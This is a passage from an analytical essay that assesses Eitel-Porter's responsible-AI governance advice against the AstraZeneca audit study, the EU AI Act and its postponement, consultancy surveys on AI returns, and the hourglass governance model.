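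*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that changing people's behaviour, and with it the base rates, can also reconcile the fairness measures. But if good behaviour is harder for one group, the stakes of the decision have to differ between groups, which many people would also consider unfair.

The law does not supply a formula for fairness either. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) finds that the fixed statistics in fairness toolkits do not match how European courts judge discrimination, which depends heavily on context. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) adds that both lawyers and computer scientists often leave their moral assumptions unstated.

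So Eitel-Porter's claim holds only after someone has chosen a measure and decided how large a gap to tolerate. Software can then apply those choices consistently. The hospital might reasonably put equal detection first, because a missed disease is usually worse than an unnecessary follow-up test. If the follow-up were a dangerous operation, the hospital might give more weight to false alarms.

### An ethics audit at AstraZeneca

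Mökander and Floridi studied how these checks work in a large company by following AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent an ethics-based audit. Such an audit checks whether an organisation's actions match its ethical principles. They sat in on meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people. AstraZeneca had published its principles in November 2020. It had also written more detailed guidance and set up a board to review high-risk uses of AI.

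A professional services firm carried out the audit in late 2021. It examined the company's overall governance and looked closely at selected projects, but it checked processes and documents rather than code, datasets or model outputs. One employee told the researchers, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" Mökander and Floridi defend the approach as less intrusive and more useful for improving future systems, but accept that it can't verify a system's effects over time. In the hospital example, such an audit could show that nobody had required a test by age group, but not that the tool was missing older patients.

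Most of the difficulties were familiar management problems. Staff disagreed about what counted as AI, and one manager insisted that his team did only "large scale analytics". AstraZeneca settled this with a list of examples instead of a definition. The rules covered an automated test that helped assign patients to arms of a clinical trial, but not an ordinary statistical test in data analysis. This was practical, but it left the company without a full inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors relied on the business to help choose which projects to examine. That seems a serious weakness, since a manager with a troubled project has good reason not to suggest it.

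Business areas also understood risk differently. Researchers tended to think about patients, while sales staff tended to think about money and contracts. The company took more than six months to write its principles and another year to spread them, and some staff still hadn't heard of the compliance document by the time of the audit.

The audit lasted 14 weeks and took around 2,000 hours of work, or roughly one person's working year. Around four full-time staff had also worked on AI governance during 2020 and 2021. A company the size of AstraZeneca, with 76,000 employees, can easily spare this much staff time, but a small firm may not be able to.

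The study supports Eitel-Porter's advice to build on existing processes, because staff resisted checks that seemed to duplicate old ones. It also found that managers discussed the principles with their teams because an audit was approaching. But it did not measure whether the audit made any AI system less harmful. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate, though the researchers say they worked independently.

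### Bought-in models and AI agents

Systems from outside suppliers were harder to audit. AstraZeneca's rules called for robust, inclusive training data, but neither the company nor the auditors could fully see what data suppliers had used. An employee said he had tried to get the data for one system and failed. Mökander and Floridi recommend applying the same requirements to systems bought from suppliers and those built in-house, and writing them into purchasing rules and contracts. Otherwise teams could avoid scrutiny by outsourcing their riskiest projects.

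Any company that builds on a general-purpose model, such as the large language models behind chatbots, will have little or no information about the training data, which is part of Eitel-Porter's audit trail. The company can still record the supplier's documentation, the exact version of the model, the instructions and settings it chose, and the results of its own tests.

Those tests matter more when the training data is hidden. The hospital can discover that a tool misses 30% of cases in older patients without seeing any training data, by testing it on records of patients with known diagnoses. Preferably, those records have never been public, since the supplier may have trained the tool on public ones. If the tool fails, the hospital can reject it, limit it to younger patients or ask the supplier to fix it, but it probably can't find the cause itself.

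The phase gate also changes, because the same general-purpose model can draft letters and screen job applicants, and the company has to approve each use separately. The supplier may also update the model, which can change its behaviour even if the patients stay the same, so the hospital should repeat its tests whenever the version changes.

*Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, 2023) proposes auditing large language models in three layers: the developer's governance, the model itself and the applications people build with it. Most customers can audit only the applications and have to rely on the developer or outside auditors for the other two layers.

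AI agents, which use a model to carry out a series of actions, need further controls. Suppose a company lets an agent answer customers and issue refunds. Before launch, the company has to decide which accounts the agent can open, how much it can refund and when it must ask a person. The company also needs a log of every action, because the agent's final answer to a customer may not show the steps it took. The monitoring Eitel-Porter describes mainly alerts people so they can fix a problem. An alert may come too late if the agent has already sent the money, so the system also needs limits that block an action before it happens.

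### How the EU AI Act compares

The European Union's AI Act legally requires much of this procedure for high-risk systems. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who can get a loan.

| Eitel-Porter's step | Closest duties in the Act |
| --- | --- |
| Review questions | Manage risks and examine the data for bias |
| Audit trail | Write technical documentation and keep automatic logs |
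| Phase gate | Complete a conformity assessment before the system goes on the market |
| Live monitoring | Monitor the system after sale, report serious incidents and provide for human oversight |

The Act goes further than Eitel-Porter on records, because it requires logs of events while a system is running. He is stricter about review and wants an independent reviewer for every model. The Act doesn't require an outside assessor for most of the uses it lists as high-risk, including recruitment and credit scoring.

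None of the duties in the table applies yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days beforehand. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The regulation's stated reasons are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, which could leave some companies only three months to use it before their duties start.

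Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only postpones those requirements. Someone who thinks the requirements are reasonable could also object to the delay, because people affected by these systems have to wait longer for protection.

Other parts of the Act are already in force. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the amendment didn't suspend the bans on certain practices or the duties on developers of general-purpose models. Those developers generally have to give documentation to companies that build on their models and publish a summary of their training data. They don't have to let customers inspect the data itself, but customers can add the documentation and summary to their audit trail.

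The amendment also makes it easier to test models by group, because companies may now use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias in a wider range of AI systems. They may do so only when it is strictly necessary and other data won't work, and they must delete the data afterwards.

High-risk systems put on the market before the new dates are exempt from the high-risk duties unless someone later makes significant changes to their design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Suppose a private hospital buys its diagnostic tool in 2027 and the local population then ages. The tool misses more and more older patients, but its design hasn't changed, so the Act's high-risk duties may never apply to it. Medical-device law would still apply, but testing the tool by age would be up to the hospital.

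## The evidence for the advice and how the article has been cited

Eitel-Porter also argues that good governance helps a company run AI on a large scale and make money from it. A company with a few models can leave them with their original developers and track them in an Excel sheet. Once it has many, new teams take over models they didn't build and may not know what each one is for. Datasets grow, bias can develop and performance can suffer. The company then needs documentation, monitoring and tools just to keep its models working, and responsible AI needs the same things.

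Eitel-Porter is most convincing about keeping records. Suppose a bank's credit model becomes less accurate a year after its developer has left. The new team needs to know what data she trained it on. A regulator looking into complaints that the model is unfair needs the same information, and both can get it from one document.

The overlap is smaller for monitoring, since the hospital in the earlier example could track overall detection carefully and still not notice that its tool was missing older patients. Some controls also reduce the number of models a company can use. If an ethics board rejects a profitable model, the company may have acted well, but the decision doesn't help it scale. A company interested only in growth could adopt the controls that keep its models accurate and skip the rest. Eitel-Porter therefore needs evidence that the ethical controls are profitable too, and his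 figures don't provide it.

### The figures on risk and scaling

Eitel-Porter's most alarming figure is that by 2022, 85% of AI projects "could" deliver erroneous outcomes because of bias in the data, the algorithms or the teams managing them. It comes from a press release by the research and advisory company Gartner (2018), which predicted less cautiously that they "will" do so through 2022.

Gartner's 85% figure is a forecast, not a result of its survey of chief information officers, 4% of whom had implemented AI. The release doesn't explain how Gartner made the forecast or define an erroneous outcome. A model might count whether it misjudges one applicant in a million or rejects every woman, so nobody could check afterwards whether the forecast had come true.

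Eitel-Porter also cites Accenture research in which 63% of leaders thought it crucial to monitor AI systems, though most were unsure how, and 60% needed a human to override an AI system at least once a month. He doesn't say how many people Accenture asked or how it worded the questions.

The override figure is especially hard to interpret. The 60% would include a bank whose staff correct one decision in 100,000 each month as well as one whose staff correct half. Overrides can also be a good sign, because they show that someone is checking. The Amsterdam judges might have thought better of Uber's human reviews if the reviewers had overturned more suspensions.

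He also cites Accenture for the claim that 87% of companies struggle to move AI projects from proof of concept (a small trial) into production. In a large Accenture survey from 2019, 76% of executives said they struggled to scale AI across the business (Awalegaonkar, Berkey and colleagues, 2020, *AI*). The questions may have differed, but either figure would support the claim that scaling is hard.

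Neither number shows that weak ethics governance is the reason. The top obstacles executives named in the 2019 survey included the lack of a supportive organisational structure, poor data foundations and employees who didn't adopt the tools. Governance might help with the first, but a company could fix all three without checking whether its models treat people fairly.

### Nearly three times the return

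Eitel-Porter's main financial claim is that companies "strategically scaling AI" report nearly three times the return of companies running isolated trials. This matches Accenture's 2019 survey of 1,500 executives in 12 countries. All worked for companies with revenues of at least $1 billion, so the results may not apply to small firms.

Awalegaonkar and colleagues divided companies into three groups. They put 80–85% in the first, which ran experiments but rarely extended them, and 15–20% in the second, the "strategic scalers". Fewer than 5% had reached the third, where AI was part of the whole business. The strategic scalers reported an average return of 86% on their AI investments, compared with 32% for the first group.

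Accenture's description of the groups makes this result less impressive. It says strategic scalers have a return of 70% or higher and succeed in at least 70% of their attempts to scale AI, but doesn't make clear whether it used these thresholds to choose the group or observed them afterwards. If it chose the group this way, the higher returns partly result from how it sorted the companies.

For example, if ten companies had returns of 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and governance had no effect on any of them, the four with returns of at least 70% would average 85% and the other six would average 35%. The first group's average would be 2.4 times as high only because the companies were divided by return.

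The executives also estimated the returns themselves. About two-thirds of the respondents held technology, data, AI or innovation posts, so many were assessing work they were responsible for. Only 231 of the 1,500 were chief financial officers.

Accenture adds that the difference in returns is worth $110 million per company on average. This figure appears to be 54% of $204 million, the average amount each company spent on AI over three years (the total was $306 billion). But Accenture also says that strategic scalers spend less than the others. If so, their higher percentage applies to a smaller sum, and the real difference in money is less than $110 million.

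Even an accurate measure of returns wouldn't show that ethics governance caused them. The strategic scalers were 1.7 times as likely as the first group to make sure employees understood and applied responsible AI, but they differed in many other ways too. They had better data and more experienced staff, and 71% had a clear strategy and operating model for scaling AI, compared with half of the first group. Any of these differences could have raised returns, and so could something Accenture didn't measure, such as good management. Higher returns could also have led to better governance, since a company that already makes money from AI can afford more training and controls.

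Accenture associates a responsible AI framework mainly with the third group, which fewer than 5% of companies had reached. It gives no separate return for that group, and its advice on how to get there comes from its own experience. So the figure Eitel-Porter quotes describes companies most of which, in Accenture's scheme, had not yet reached the kind of governance he recommends.

His sentence is accurate, because he writes only that these companies "report" higher returns. But he places it directly after his claim that governance for responsible AI helps a company achieve high-performing AI, so a reader could easily take it as proof of that claim. On a web page about the survey, Accenture calls the link between scaling and company valuation a "positive correlation". Its press release, *Failure to Scale Artificial Intelligence Could Put 75% of Organizations Out of Business*, instead presents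 the higher returns of the "top performers" as a result of their shift from experimenting with AI to building the company around it.

### Newer surveys

Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 also comes from consultancies, which have the same commercial interest as Accenture. In a survey by the accounting and consulting firm EY (2025), 72% of senior executives said their organisations had integrated and scaled AI in most or all initiatives, but only a third of companies had proper controls for responsible AI. Even if all the companies with controls had scaled AI, about 39% had scaled it without them. EY presented this gap as a warning, and it may well be one, but it also suggests that companies can, by their own account, scale AI without the governance Eitel-Porter considers critical.

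In a second wave of the survey, EY asked about ten measures, from publishing principles to independent audits, and found that companies had adopted seven on average. EY reports that companies with governance measures such as real-time monitoring were "breaking through where others are stalling" in turning AI investments into profit. This is closer to the evidence Eitel-Porter needs, because it compares companies by their governance rather than by how far they have scaled. But it doesn't show that governance caused the profit, since a company whose AI brings in a lot of money has more to lose from a failure and so more reason to pay for real-time monitoring.

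Accenture later surveyed 1,000 companies for *Responsible AI From Compliance To Confidence* and rated them on a four-stage scale of maturity. Respondents expected an 18% gain in revenue from reaching a stage that no company had yet reached, so the figure is an expectation rather than a measured result.

Accenture's *Front-Runners' Guide to Scaling AI* (2025) draws on another survey, from June and July 2024, which covered responsible AI among many other topics. According to VentureBeat's *5 strategies that separate AI leaders from the 92% still stuck in pilot mode*, only 8% of companies counted as front-runners, meaning they had scaled several strategic AI projects. In the 2019 survey, Accenture had put 16% of companies beyond the experimental stage. The lower figure probably reflects a stricter definition of success rather than a decline in companies' ability to use AI.

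Accenture's own projects are a useful test of the advice, because the company had adopted responsible AI controls by 2020. Forrester's *Your AI Reinvention Needs An Engine* reports that Accenture has run 12,000 projects using generative AI or AI agents since 2023, and that 13% of them have scaled. Some of the others may not have been worth scaling, and projects for clients may not have followed Accenture's internal rules. Even so, a company that knows a lot about governance can evidently still find it hard to scale AI projects.

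Other consultancies explain the difficulty differently. In a BCG survey of 152 chief executives, released in July 2026, nearly nine in ten said AI was cutting costs or raising revenue in targeted areas, but most organisations struggled to increase its financial impact. High performers were about seven times more likely to redesign workflows and reshape the business from end to end with AI. This is also a correlation, and BCG sells advice on reorganising companies. But reorganisation is a plausible rival explanation for why some companies succeed, and it has little to do with ethics.

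Governance can also cause delays. PwC (2025), in a survey report on responsible AI in American companies, warns that committees can become a bottleneck if they have to review every AI system. The finance boards that Hadley and colleagues studied limited such delays by examining low-risk models less closely. Eitel-Porter says little about adjusting reviews to risk, but a company that wants his controls to support scaling will probably need to make that adjustment.

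A large company could produce better evidence by introducing a phase gate in a randomly chosen half of its divisions, and in the rest a year later. It could then compare how many models went live in each half, how much they earned and how many complaints they caused. None of these surveys makes such a comparison.

### What researchers had studied

Eitel-Porter had little empirical research to draw on when he wrote. In *AI governance*, Birkstedt, Minkkinen and colleagues reviewed the research published between 2010 and 2021. They found 1,071 articles in three databases and kept 68 after checking relevance and quality. Only three of these were empirical studies. Four were literature reviews, and the other 61 were conceptual, meaning they offered arguments, definitions or frameworks.

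The review's count is incomplete because the researchers left out medical databases, and their quality score favoured older work by giving extra points to papers with more citations. Their table of papers by theme doesn't include Eitel-Porter's article. Still, only a very different selection of papers would reverse a ratio of 61 to 3. The gaps that Birkstedt and colleagues identified include how organisations put AI governance into practice and whether ethical principles and regulation work, and Eitel-Porter's advice depends on the answers to both questions.

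The subject was also very new. Of the 68 papers, 45 appeared in 2020 or 2021, and the earliest dated from 2017. A practitioner writing in 2020 therefore had to rely mostly on experience, and it would be unfair to fault Eitel-Porter for not citing trials, because no one had run any.

Later studies, such as those of ethics boards and of AstraZeneca's audit, have added some detail on how companies apply such advice, but have not shown whether it works. Ribeiro, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Effective AI Governance*, examined nine reviews published between 2020 and 2024. They found that only some described concrete mechanisms for organisations, such as audit procedures or ethics committees, and they called for researchers to test governance practices empirically. Their search was quick and covered only two computing libraries, and one person did the screening, so it could easily have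 missed research in management or law.

### The hourglass model

The clearest example of academics using Eitel-Porter's article comes from the University of Turku in Finland, where Birkstedt and his co-authors also work. In *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (2022), Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues write that there are few comprehensive, practice-oriented frameworks for governing AI, and cite Eitel-Porter's as one. They also cite him for the idea that a company should align its use of AI with its wider strategy.

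They then propose their own framework, the hourglass model. It is named for the way requirements flow down from society, through the organisation and into each AI system, like sand through an hourglass. The model has three layers, which the earlier car insurance example can illustrate.

| Layer | What it covers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Environmental | Laws, ethical guidelines and pressure from stakeholders | EU law bans different premiums for women and men |
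| Organisational | The company's AI strategy, its values and the risks it will accept | Managers decide how to treat factors that correlate with sex |
| AI system | The work of designing, checking and running each system | Developers look for stand-ins for sex and monitor whether prices comply |

Developers also report on their systems so that managers have an overview of all the AI the company uses. The company can try to influence the rules it has to follow.

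The bottom layer is the most detailed, with eight components: the AI system, its algorithms, its data, its risks and impacts, transparency, accountability, development and operations, and compliance. Mäntymäki and colleagues break these into tasks numbered up to 67 and assign them to stages in the system's life. Much of the work falls in the design stage, when the team decides what it will later measure and who will be responsible.

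The hourglass model adds several things to Eitel-Porter's procedure. It starts with outside requirements that a company can't choose to ignore, whereas he starts with the company's values. It includes a register in which every AI system has its own identifier, which AstraZeneca lacked when its auditors arrived. It also includes a head of AI and a separate owner for each system and each algorithm, which makes it harder for two committees to each assume that the other has dealt with a problem. Finally, it includes contestability, meaning that people can challenge a system's decisions, as the Uber drivers wanted to do.

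Eitel-Porter's article covers the role of employees better than the hourglass model does. The model's list of tasks includes nothing like his fire wardens or his advice on protecting employees who object, so a company could complete every task while its staff kept quiet about a problem they had all noticed. The length of the list may also put off smaller firms, although they could start with the register and the named owners.

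The Turku researchers developed the hourglass model with companies that use AI or advise on it, and tried it with a large Finnish financial company. They report no results from that trial and describe the model as a starting point. They cite Eitel-Porter's article as an early example of practical guidance and to support one general point about strategy, but they don't test its advice. They base the model's detailed controls on research into software development, data management and law.

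### Eitel-Porter's later work

Eitel-Porter has continued to write about the subject, including in *Governing the Machine*, a 2025 book with Paul Dongha and Miriam Vogel. His first follow-up was *Responsible AI*, a report with Corcoran and Connolly that Accenture published in March 2021, less than six months after the article. It described how Accenture used 25 questions to compare clients with their peers. The questions covered a client's motives and challenges, and how mature its people, processes and technology were.

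Such a comparison can show executives that their company is behind, which may persuade them to act. But it measures a company against other companies, not against a standard. If most insurers never test whether their prices depend on factors that stand in for sex, an insurer that also skips this test will look normal.

The report also included a new finding that only 11% of the risk managers surveyed said they could fully deal with the risks of adopting AI across the company, according to Eitel-Porter and colleagues. Risk managers are better placed to judge this than most executives, though a low figure also benefits a firm that sells help with risk.

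The 2021 report arranged the advice under four pillars: organisational, operational, technical and reputational. The reputational pillar reflects the article's concern with brand damage. By 2022, culture and training had replaced reputation as a pillar. This was sensible, because a company can train its staff and protect those who speak up, but its reputation depends largely on what they then do.
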